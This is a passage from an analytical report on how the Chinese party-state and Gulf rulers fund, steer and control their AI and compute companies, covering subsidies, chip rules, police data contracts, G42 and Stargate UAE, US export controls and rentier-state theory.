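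Private companies also received public money. The carmaker Geely got $141 million in subsidies in 2011, equal to more than half of its net profit. Huawei's employees own its shares, and its founder has a veto. Yet in 1998 a state bank provided 3.9 billion yuan of credit to finance purchases of Huawei's equipment. State-owned ZTE, by contrast, raised money on the stock market.

Milhaupt and Zheng call this system state capture, using the term broadly to cover everything from bribery to alliances in which a company's success becomes a government goal. In their view, large companies of every kind prosper by getting close to the state and showing that they can deliver what it wants. Their account usefully corrects the idea that the party simply gives orders. But their evidence mostly predates the tightening of party control under Xi Jinping, and although it shows that companies won favours and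 ignored inconvenient instructions, it doesn't show that any could defy the top leadership. Kardon and Rithmire (2025), in *Party-State Capitalism*, argue that over the following decade intervention went beyond state ownership and increasingly served the security of the regime.

### Party committees and one-percent stakes

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires the company to support the organisation's activities. By official figures, 73 percent of private companies had one at the end of 2017. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board votes, and the same person usually heads both. In private companies, the party organisation's formal role is mainly to promote party policy and see that the company obeys the law.

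Many party committees in private companies probably do little more than hold study sessions, but they still give officials a source of information inside the company and a way to pass on instructions without a public order. Their influence is hard to measure because such instructions leave no record.

Small stakes with special rights are easier to trace. In 2020 a state-backed investor paid 10.7 million yuan for 1 percent of a subsidiary of Weibo, the social media company. The investor got the right to appoint one of three directors and to veto some decisions about content and future financing. In 2021 another state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and also got one of three board seats. A similar investor later took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary.

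Unlike a chaebol family, the state does not need a chain of companies or much money, because its rights come from the contract. The known stakes seem designed for censorship and are mostly in businesses that publish news or video, but the state could ask for similar rights in a company that runs data centres or trains models.

### Investment funds and subsidies

Guidance funds combine government money with money from state companies, banks and private investors, and professional managers invest it in industries that officials choose. By early 2020 there were more than 1,700 of these funds. Their combined target was 11 trillion yuan, but they had raised less than half of it. Announced totals for Chinese programmes are therefore likely to overstate the money raised.

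Direct subsidies are easier to study because listed companies have had to disclose them since 2007. In *Picking Winners?*, Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) followed all non-financial companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges until 2018, as total annual subsidies rose from $4 billion to $29 billion. They estimated each company's productivity relative to its industry, then tested which companies received more subsidies and how their productivity changed afterwards.

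The Chinese government gave larger subsidies to companies with more assets and higher profits, but lower productivity. Size was by far the strongest predictor of how much a company received, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a summary of the research. Subsidised companies' productivity then fell slightly, and even subsidies meant for research or better equipment had no detectable benefit for productivity. Employment rose in the year of the subsidy and fell back the next, possibly because companies hired temporarily to qualify.

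Interviews suggest that these results are poor partly because companies often hire brokers to find and apply for subsidies in return for a share of the money, and company managers may barely know what a subsidy is for. A large company can presumably make more of these applications at once.

Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. It follows each company over time, so the negative link means that a company tended to receive more subsidies after its own productivity was low. Officials may have been helping it through a difficult period, and its productivity might have fallen further without the help. The data leave out cheap loans, state shareholdings and every unlisted company, including Huawei. *Picking Winners in China* is a little more favourable, reporting that subsidies promoted innovation in high-technology industries but reduced companies' economic performance.

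These findings resemble Beason and Weinstein's for Japan, where support went disproportionately to slow-growing sectors. The Chinese findings suggest that subsidies strengthen the position of large companies without making them better. Private companies as a group, however, received the largest share of subsidies in 2018, ahead of central and local state companies.

### Who builds China's AI capacity

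In November 2017 the science ministry named the first members of an AI "national team", each of which was to build an open platform for other companies to use. The ministry assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. It later added SenseTime for computer vision and, in 2019, ten more companies, including Huawei, the surveillance camera maker Hikvision and the insurer Ping An. Almost all were already leaders in their fields, so the title mostly recognized existing success.

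Ping An is hard to classify as either state-owned or private. Among its ten largest shareholders in 2012, state investors held 8.4 percent of its shares, domestic non-state investors 16.3 percent and foreign investors 13.4 percent. Ping An reported that nobody controlled it. *Fortune* treated it as private that year, while a Chinese ranking of private companies left it out.

Much of the computing capacity belongs to the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and to the state telephone companies. The government influences where they build. Its "East Data, West Computing" plan of 2022 set up eight national hubs to move data processing towards western regions with cheap land and electricity. The government is now preparing a much larger national network. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan in which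 80 percent of the technology would be Chinese.

| Programme | Planned investment | Year announced |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, first phase | 139 billion yuan | 2014 |
| National chip fund, second phase | 204 billion yuan | 2019 |
| National chip fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan | 2024 |
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan | 2025 |
| Alibaba's cloud and AI plan | 380 billion yuan over three years | 2025 |
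| National data-centre network (draft) | About $295 billion over five years | 2026 |

Alibaba's plan alone is larger than the latest phase of the chip fund, so the state depends on private companies for much of the buildout. The draft network would cost about $59 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Epoch AI projects the large cloud companies will invest in 2026. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart 2026) gives a higher figure of $532 billion over five years, or about $106 billion a year. It also reports an industry ministry target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). The two sums may cover different projects, and neither shows how much the treasury would pay.

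### Rules on chips

The government also decides which chips many of these data centres may use. In November 2025 Reuters reported official guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Some provinces cut electricity prices for data centres that used Chinese chips. Hart reports that buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence for them.

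American policy pushes in the same direction. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that new US rules in November 2026 will restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad. Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

The main beneficiaries are Huawei and Cambricon, a listed chip designer. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) predicts that the two companies will dominate the Chinese market for AI servers. A new national champion can make a market less concentrated if it competes with foreign suppliers, but not if the government removes them. Suppose Nvidia and Huawei each have 40 percent of a market and Cambricon has 20 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, is 3,600. If Nvidia has to leave and the other two divide its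 customers in proportion to their size, the index rises to about 5,560.

Huawei also runs a cloud and trains its own models, so it could make competitors wait for scarce chips. Alibaba and Baidu design their own chips, which gives them some protection that small developers lack.

### Government data as a reward

Procurement gives AI companies revenue, and sometimes data they could not get elsewhere. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies this in facial recognition. A police force that hires a company to analyse its camera footage may let the company train its software on that footage. The company can then use the improved software in products for shops or offices.

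The economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and matched them with 28,023 public security contracts from 2013 to 2019. Only 1,095 of the companies, or 14 percent, had any government contract. The economists called a contract "data-rich" if it came from a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) that had recently bought more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. They then compared the number of new software products that companies released before and after their first contract.

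This is a better comparison than one between contract winners and all other companies, because any police contract can bring money, prestige and political contacts. If those benefits are similar for both kinds of contract, the difference in outcomes isolates the effect of the data. The table shows the estimated increase in a company's total releases three years after the contract.

| Type of software | After a data-scarce contract | After a data-rich contract | Difference |
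|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The differences equal 20.2 percent of earlier commercial output and 51.9 percent of earlier government output. Companies that won data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, but the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts. Controlling for company characteristics, contract size and local GDP did not change the result much.

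However, a count of products does not measure their value. The economists sorted the software by customer using a neural network, which was right only about 72 percent of the time. They also did not observe the footage each company received, only how many cameras the local authorities had bought.

The state can give this advantage to some companies and not others, which matters most for the balance of power. Unlike a GPU, which only one developer can use at a time, the same footage can be copied and used for training by any number of companies. The authorities could share it widely without buying anything more, though that would expose the people in the footage to even more companies. Instead, they tie access to contracts, which gives some companies a lead and a strong reason to stay on good terms with the police.

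### Unrest, police purchases and innovation

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) ask whether this exchange also strengthens the regime. They combined the procurement records with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by 0.20 standard deviations the next quarter.

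Unrest and police purchases might both rise for some other reason, such as rapid local growth. The economists therefore also made an estimate using only the part of unrest predicted by local weather on days with unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep people at home, but it is unlikely to affect a police budget directly. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

The study tested whether the technology worked by measuring how strongly unrest responded to favourable weather. A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI weakened the response by about a quarter, and AI together with more cameras weakened it by more than half. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that the effect did not simply come from better-run local governments. The one-quarter estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error half the size of the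 effect.

Companies also gained from police contracts that followed unusually high unrest. Two years after winning one, a company had released about ten more products, an increase of 48.6 percent. The additional products included commercial software, and the company was about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no harm to companies without contracts, and possibly some benefit.

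This last result weakens the case that police contracts entrench the winners by shutting out their competitors. The study is stronger evidence that power shifted between the state and citizens. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation. Facial recognition may also be a special case, because police cameras produce the data it needs. Street footage is much less useful for training a language model.

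### The campaign of 2020 to 2022

For about two years the party-state used its power openly against the country's largest technology companies. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later, the authorities stopped the share listing of Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled. The listing would have raised at least $34 billion, a world record.

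In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China, for forcing merchants not to sell on competing platforms. Alibaba accepted the fine without a court challenge. That July, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the internet regulator opened a security review and soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange a year later and paid an 8 billion yuan fine. In January 2023 Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma gave up control of its financial affiliate, Ant Group, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent.

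The government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects in July 2021. This destroyed the main business of TAL, which the science ministry had put on the national team two years earlier. Being a national champion did not protect a company once its business conflicted with the leadership's wishes.

Political connections did not help either. Ma was a party member, and Tencent's founder had sat in the national parliament. These companies had enormous market shares, hundreds of millions of users and plenty of money, but they could not block the measures or even contest them publicly. The campaign also fits Milhaupt and Zheng's observation that the state intervenes mainly as a regulator, since the state changed how Alibaba did business without needing to own it.

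Some of the measures had ordinary justifications. Alibaba's exclusive deals harmed merchants and smaller platforms, and American and European authorities were investigating large technology companies at the same time. A tougher competition policy is not in itself evidence of one-party control. The Chinese case stands out for how quickly several agencies acted after Ma's speech and how little the companies could do in court or parliament.

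The government softened its approach from 2022, as growth slowed and investors pulled out. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, and Alibaba's investment plan followed within days. The change in approach suggests that the companies had some leverage, because the leadership needed their investment, jobs and technology, though the leadership still decided when the pressure would end.

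### Competition below the party

Several of China's leading AI developers, including DeepSeek, ByteDance and Moonshot, were never on the national team list, which suggests that the party does not simply choose winners. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that paid for its early chips, and its R1 model of January 2025 came close to the best American reasoning models at the time.

These companies compete fiercely. After DeepSeek released a very cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent and Baidu made two of its own free, which companies with secure monopolies would have had no reason to do.

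Local governments also compete for data centres. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble in which some major cities lost investments to towns and counties. A company without backing in Beijing may therefore find a sponsor elsewhere. This competition also leads to waste, and Chen reports concerns about overbuilding. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. If the central government responds by allowing only a few large projects, it could save money but remove one of the main obstacles to concentration.

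Competition limits how far any company can entrench itself, but it probably strengthens the party. The party can punish one of a dozen capable developers without endangering its AI strategy, whereas Japan has staked much more on Noetra. Huawei may be the exception, because it is China's main domestic chip supplier and would be very difficult to replace as long as China cannot freely buy American chips.

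Companies that the state did not initially choose as champions can still be drawn into the system. DeepSeek's founder attended Xi's meeting in 2025, and Hart reports that the company plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek, which once bought its own Nvidia chips, would then depend on a national champion for hardware and on officials for land and power. It may want the Huawei chips because they are available and affordable.

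### Who the safeguards restrain

Chinese law limits private monopolies. The Anti-Monopoly Law, which the legislature strengthened in 2022, bans companies from using data, algorithms or platform rules to exclude competitors. Fines can reach 10 percent of annual sales, or up to five times the normal amount in especially serious cases. The law could help a start-up if, for example, a dominant cloud company refused without good reason to sell it computing time.

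The law is much weaker against the state. It also forbids officials from abusing their powers to restrict competition, but the competition agency cannot fine a ministry or province and can only recommend that a higher authority order a correction. The 2022 version states that the party leads anti-monopoly work, so the agency cannot independently check the party's choice of champions.

Fair competition review is meant to stop policies that harm competition before they take effect. Under rules in force since August 2024, agencies must check whether a proposed measure would favour particular companies, for example through selective tax breaks or subsidies. This could curb provinces that protect local firms. But a measure can be exempt if it serves national security or strengthens the country's capacity for independent innovation, provided that it has a time limit and no available alternative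 would harm competition less. Officials can plausibly put most AI programmes in one of those categories, and the agency that wants the policy often carries out the review itself.

Milhaupt and Zheng (2016), in *Reforming China's State-Owned Enterprises*, argue that meaningful reform depends on institutions that treat all companies neutrally, rather than on changing who owns them. The review system and a 2025 order barring local governments from creating investment funds just to attract companies are steps in that direction. But central leaders can still make exceptions for the industries they care about most.

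Anti-corruption investigations have had more visible consequences. In 2022 the party's disciplinary body investigated the head of the national chip fund and several executives at the company that managed its investments. In 2025 a court gave a suspended death sentence for corruption to Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company that the fund had backed. Such penalties probably discourage theft, but they do little to show whether the fund chose the right companies. The disciplinary body also answers to the same leadership that sets the fund's goals. In 2024, two years after the investigations began, the government launched the fund's third phase, which was slightly larger than the first two combined.

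## How Gulf rulers control their AI companies

Gulf rulers or their relatives often chair their countries' AI companies and the funds behind them, so they need fewer formal controls than China's leaders, who direct companies through party committees, appointments and regulators. In Abu Dhabi, one man leads the council that makes AI policy, controls the company that builds the data centres and serves as national security adviser. The strongest restraint on the Gulf companies is the United States, which decides whether they can buy advanced chips and uses that power mainly to protect its own security.

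### Who chairs the companies and funds

G42, the national champion of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), builds data centres, sells cloud services and trains models. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and a brother of the president. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), he also controls the company. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) identifies him as chairman of the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy.

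Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an AI investment company that G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded in 2024. MGX has raised $49 billion through a single AI fund, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) lists sovereign wealth among the fields he oversees. He chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the world's largest state funds.

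| Company | Chair | Chair's other posts | Known owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | Sheikh Tahnoon | National security adviser, head of Abu Dhabi's AI council | Tahnoon, Mubadala, Microsoft and others |
| MGX (UAE) | Sheikh Tahnoon | As above | Mubadala and G42, as founders |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | Mohammed bin Salman | Crown prince, prime minister, chair of the Public Investment Fund | Public Investment Fund |
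| Qai (Qatar) | Abdulla Al Misnad | Not a ruling-family post | Qatar Investment Authority |

Saudi Arabia has the simplest arrangement, since the crown prince chairs the government, the fund and the company. Qatar's venture, Qai, is the newest. The Qatar Investment Authority set it up in December 2025 and announced a $20 billion partnership with the Canadian investor Brookfield. The ruling family is linked to Qai through the Authority, whose chairman is a family member and also governor of the central bank.

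G42 does not publish its owners' stakes or full accounts, so outsiders cannot estimate Tahnoon's share of its profits the way they can estimate a chaebol family's from published stakes. Observers also disagree about what kind of company G42 is. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) calls it state-run but also refers to its "royal owner". The difference matters to Emiratis because it determines whether the profits belong to the treasury or to a sheikh.

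Tahnoon's position is safe from competitors, courts and voters, but his brother, the president, can still weaken it. In January 2026 Abu Dhabi placed ADQ, a large state fund that Tahnoon had chaired, under a holding company chaired by the crown prince, who is the president's son. A Gulf ruler can therefore change who controls a national champion much faster than the Korean parliament can, but nobody else in the country can force him to.

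### Stargate UAE, from announcement to first buildings

In May 2025 Presidents Mohamed bin Zayed and Donald Trump announced plans for a 5 GW data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 was to build the campus on 10 square miles, and American companies were to help operate it. The first large project there is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster. The Straits Times puts its cost at $30 billion. G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States.

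The campus had already been announced, but in September 2025 G42 was still negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI and had signed none of them as tenants, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). Microsoft, which already owned part of G42, was one of the two companies furthest along in the talks.

Chips took even longer, because American rules required a licence for every sale and officials disagreed about whether to trust G42, which had a history of ties to Huawei. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 and HUMAIN, enough for a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre in each country. G42's share covered half of the campus's first 200 MW and 2 percent of its total planned capacity.

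| Part of the project | Capacity | Chips needed at the same ratio | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 200 MW | 70,000 | Buildings finished, testing under way |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 350,000 | Under construction |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 1.75 million | Planned, probably over several sites |

Just Security reports that only a first batch of advanced chips, of unknown size, had reached G42 by July 2026. That month the Commerce Department let approved users in the UAE buy such chips without a licence. The approved users, listed in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), are Emirati government agencies, eight American technology companies, G42, and G42's cloud business, Core42. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise. The department expected both to become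 American companies by then.

The approvals have also drawn suspicion in Washington. Just Security notes that the first ones came after Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee lists at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE and raises the possibility of "pay to play". The report is partisan, and the timing does not prove that the approvals were given in return for the investment. But Tahnoon has a conflict of interest whatever his motive, because he negotiates for his country while investing for himself, and no Emirati parliament or newspaper can investigate it.

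Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary, has finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 MW (Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). The site is entering commissioning, the testing before normal operation, and workers are preparing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nineteen months after the announcement, the campus had about 4 percent of its planned capacity built, and probably none in regular use.

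### Who may use the compute

The 2025 agreement reserved the campus's compute for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE will also let every government agency and commercial institution in the country connect to the most advanced models. Both are possible because an Emirati bank, for example, can rent computing time from Oracle without owning a chip. The partners do not appear to have published how much capacity local users will get or at what price.

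The rule behind the July list was written to keep chips away from China, but it also protects G42 from competitors in the UAE. The only two Emirati companies on the list belong to the same group, and the list excludes state-owned corporations and government contractors. An independent Emirati cloud company can apply to join, and American officials should decide within 30 days. Until it is approved, it needs a licence for its chips, while G42 does not. Start-ups that only want to rent compute are better off, since they can choose among several American clouds.

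The Emirati state will be one of the largest users. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes November agreements between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investors and energy companies. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. MGX already owns OpenAI shares, which makes Abu Dhabi a part-owner of OpenAI as well as its landlord and customer. These ties make it harder for OpenAI to refuse a request from Abu Dhabi, and they give Abu Dhabi more to lose if it falls out with OpenAI.

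### What the war changed

Iran's war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and data centres were early targets. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. According to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, satellite images from July showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain.

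Emirati officials are redesigning the campus. According to The Straits Times, the first phase will stay where it is, with added protection, and the rest will probably be spread across the country. Officials are considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for military and other sensitive data, and missile and drone interceptors. G42 says the work is going as planned and that it continually reviews the details.

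Analysts disagree about how much the Iran war has weakened the business case for Gulf data centres. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that Iran tried to frighten investors away and failed, because the region's basic advantages remain. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar still plan a combined 8 to 10 GW. A more pessimistic analysis in Just Security assumes a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance costing 0.5 percent of the investment. Under those fairly mild assumptions, a data centre in the UAE probably earns less than one in the United States.

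Announcements since then fit both views. According to *Al-Eqtisadiah*'s *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), Amazon has promised up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia by 2028, while HUMAIN plans more than 6 GW and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Amazon's promise is less than 1 percent of HUMAIN's planned capacity. If foreign companies commit only a little, the state will have to bear more of the risk, and the projects will depend even more on the rulers who finance and defend them.

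Residents also carry some of the risk, and they have little reliable information about it. The German broadcaster DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes. Residents also share the burden of the campus's electricity use, which at full size could equal a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

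### Rent, taxes and consent

Economic rent is income from a resource beyond the cost of bringing it into use, where that cost includes a normal profit. A rentier state gets much of its revenue from rent that foreigners pay, usually for oil or gas. The economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran this way in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea for the Arab world in the 1980s. In their account, a government that needs taxes has to bargain with the people who pay them, who may demand a say in how it spends the money. A government with oil revenue can avoid this bargaining and hand out jobs, housing and subsidies, which give citizens a reason to accept having less say.

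The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Leaving out the adjustments for particular years, his main equation was:

Regimeᵢ,ₜ = a + b₁Oilᵢ,ₜ₋₅ + b₂Mineralsᵢ,ₜ₋₅ + b₃log(Income)ᵢ,ₜ₋₅ + b₄Islamᵢ + b₅OECDᵢ + b₆Regimeᵢ,ₜ₋₅ + error

Regime is country i's score on a democracy scale from 0 to 10 in year t. Oil and Minerals are exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. The other terms control for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and how democratic the country already was. Ross found that b₁ was negative and statistically significant, even when he controlled for differences specific to the Middle East. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria would lose about 1.5 points on the democracy scale.

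He also found tentative support for three explanations. Oil states taxed less and spent more on patronage, they spent more on their armed forces and police, and their oil wealth did not move people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to help citizens organise.

The most serious criticism is that countries differ in ways the equation leaves out. Weak institutions, for example, may make a country autocratic and also leave it reliant on oil, because other industries fail to develop. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), therefore compares countries with their own past, using records that go back to 1800, and finds no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. Michael Herb adds that a Gulf state without oil would have been much poorer, and poor countries are less often democratic, so the net effect of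 oil may be small.

Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appeared only after governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Before that, foreign companies kept much of the money. This answer is persuasive for the Gulf, and it suggests that rent matters politically only if the ruler receives it. It better explains why oil autocracies last than how countries became autocratic, since the Gulf's ruling families were in power before the oil.

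Recent tax changes are a modest test of the idea that taxation brings representation. The UAE introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and a corporate tax in 2023, and Saudi Arabia tripled its value-added tax to 15 percent in 2020. Neither country gave its citizens more control over spending. In the UAE, the elected half of the Federal National Council still has only advisory powers, and the government chooses who may vote for it. These taxes may be too small to make rulers share power while oil still funds so much government spending. In addition, about nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, who cannot vote.

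### Some of the companies are run well

Steffen Hertog's *Defying the Resource Curse* (2010) shows that several Gulf state companies, including the petrochemicals producer SABIC, are profitable and well managed, though one might expect from rentier-state theory that they would be wasteful and full of the ruler's friends. Hertog explains this by two conditions. The rulers had never mobilised the population with populist promises, so they did not have to use the companies to create jobs for supporters. They also had enough personal control over economic policy to shield chosen managers from ministries and relatives, and to tell them to make a profit. State companies in countries such as Algeria and Venezuela lacked one or both conditions.

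Stargate UAE gives this some support. According to an estimate in Just Security, connecting a 100 MW data centre in the UAE took about 22 months before the war, slightly less than in the United States. Khazna finished buildings for 200 MW in about 19 months, partly during the war, though they still have to pass their tests.

But in Hertog's explanation, good management depends on concentrated power. A ruler who can protect managers from greedy relatives can also shield them from journalists and auditors. Rulers can judge a chemical company by its profits and foreign customers, but a young AI company has few results to judge. HUMAIN's executives, for example, drew online mockery in May 2026 after describing big plans with few details in a podcast interview. A well-run company could also strengthen its ruler more than a wasteful one would, by giving him better tools and more money.

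### Is compute like oil?

Gulf officials hope that AI will replace some of their oil income, and Nvidia and other sellers often compare compute to oil or electricity. Yew and colleagues use the oil comparison as a warning. In the early twentieth century, Middle Eastern governments signed concessions that gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights over large areas of land. The governments remained formally sovereign, but foreigners controlled production. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in "sovereign AI" that foreign companies design, supply and maintain. They also note an important difference, which is that oil companies came to buy an existing resource, whereas AI companies say they are bringing one.

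For now, the Gulf's compute is a way of spending oil money, because it earns little of the rent that oil does. A state that sells 3 million barrels of oil a day for $50 more than each costs to produce earns about $55 billion a year, most of it rent. If that state built 5 GW of data centres at Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, it would have to invest $150 billion. At an annual return of 10 percent after paying to replace old chips, it would make $15 billion a year. Almost none of that would be rent, because the $150 billion might have earned nearly as much elsewhere.

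Unlike oil in the ground, GPUs soon go out of date. Saudi Arabia gradually bought out Aramco's American owners, taking full control by 1980, and the oil fields kept producing. If the UAE seized an American company's data centre, the machines would still need foreign software and parts, and the UAE could not buy the next generation.

Compute differs from oil most in who controls the supply. Oil exporters could cut off their customers, as the Arab producers did in 1973, but Gulf AI companies are customers for compute and can be cut off by their suppliers. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes G42's concessions so far. The company removed Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024 and built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres in February 2026. It has reportedly held early talks about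 selling a majority stake to American companies to keep its access to chips after April 2027.

The one kind of rent in this business arises when few companies may import chips, because those companies can charge more than their costs. But that rent depends on permission from Washington, and the eight American companies on the July list compete for the same customers. Compute therefore gives Gulf rulers less independence abroad than oil did. It may give them just as much power at home, because they still decide who gets land, electricity and money. Compute can also do work for the state that oil cannot, so AI may make rulers less dependent on their citizens even if it never earns them rent.

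### Whom the safeguards protect

American chip controls are the only outside rules that meaningfully constrain Gulf AI companies, and they have changed direction twice in six months. The November 2025 approvals came with strict security and reporting conditions. The July rule removed the licences that had imposed such conditions on G42, and Just Security warned that Chinese companies might now use American chips in the UAE over the internet. In November 2026 the government restricted some of this remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres anywhere to have a licence to supply large amounts of advanced compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. This requirement also covers G42, because the July approvals do not override controls on how buyers use the chips.

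HUMAIN has less freedom. The November rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Saudi Arabia is still in one of those groups, which the UAE left in July.

All these conditions concern where the chips go and whether a rival of the United States can use them, and none limits what the Emirati government may do to people in the UAE. The July rule even gave Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, easier access to some goods that American law restricts for "crime control", a category that exists partly to protect human rights abroad. The agencies' access to chips also has no expiry date, so Washington has more leverage over G42 than over the state.

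A sale of G42 would go much further than a reporting rule. Foreign governments rarely make a ruler's relative give up most of a national champion. The occupation of Japan did something similar to the zaibatsu families, but here the owner would be paid a market price. Tahnoon might still keep a good deal of control through the remaining shares, the land and his public offices. AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* describes both the plan and a possible share listing by HUMAIN as at an early stage. A listing would force HUMAIN to publish accounts, which would help outside shareholders first but would also be available to Saudi citizens.

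The main rules for state funds are the Santiago Principles of 2008, a voluntary code of 24 principles. The funds wrote them with the International Monetary Fund, in an effort that an Abu Dhabi official helped lead, when Western politicians feared that foreign states would buy strategic companies. Funds that follow the code explain their governance, separate owners from managers, and disclose any investment they make for non-financial reasons. The code serves mainly to reassure the countries that receive the money. It has no penalties, and it is unclear whether it applies to G42.

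A state fund can score highly on governance standards while one ruler controls it. In 2025 the research company Global SWF gave Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund a perfect score for governance, sustainability and resilience. The crown prince chaired the fund then and still does, and Saudi citizens had no way to vote on how he used it.

Data laws come closer to protecting residents, but they restrict the state least. The UAE's 2021 data protection law gives people rights over the information companies hold about them, but it does not apply to government data or the authorities that process it. Saudi Arabia's law covers public bodies but makes exceptions for security. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, which supervises the law, is also responsible for promoting AI and reports to the prime minister, who chairs HUMAIN. A Saudi draft law from April 2025 would go furthest in protecting foreigners,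 by letting other governments keep data in the kingdom under their own laws.

Investors and skilled workers have a different kind of protection, because they can leave. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of AI specialists in the UAE studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. The UAE has to offer such people pay, safety and decent treatment to keep them, and a long war would make that harder. Citizens who depend on the state for jobs and housing cannot threaten to leave in the same way, and low-paid migrants, whose right to stay usually depends on an employer, rarely can.

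## How economic weight becomes political power, and what AI changes

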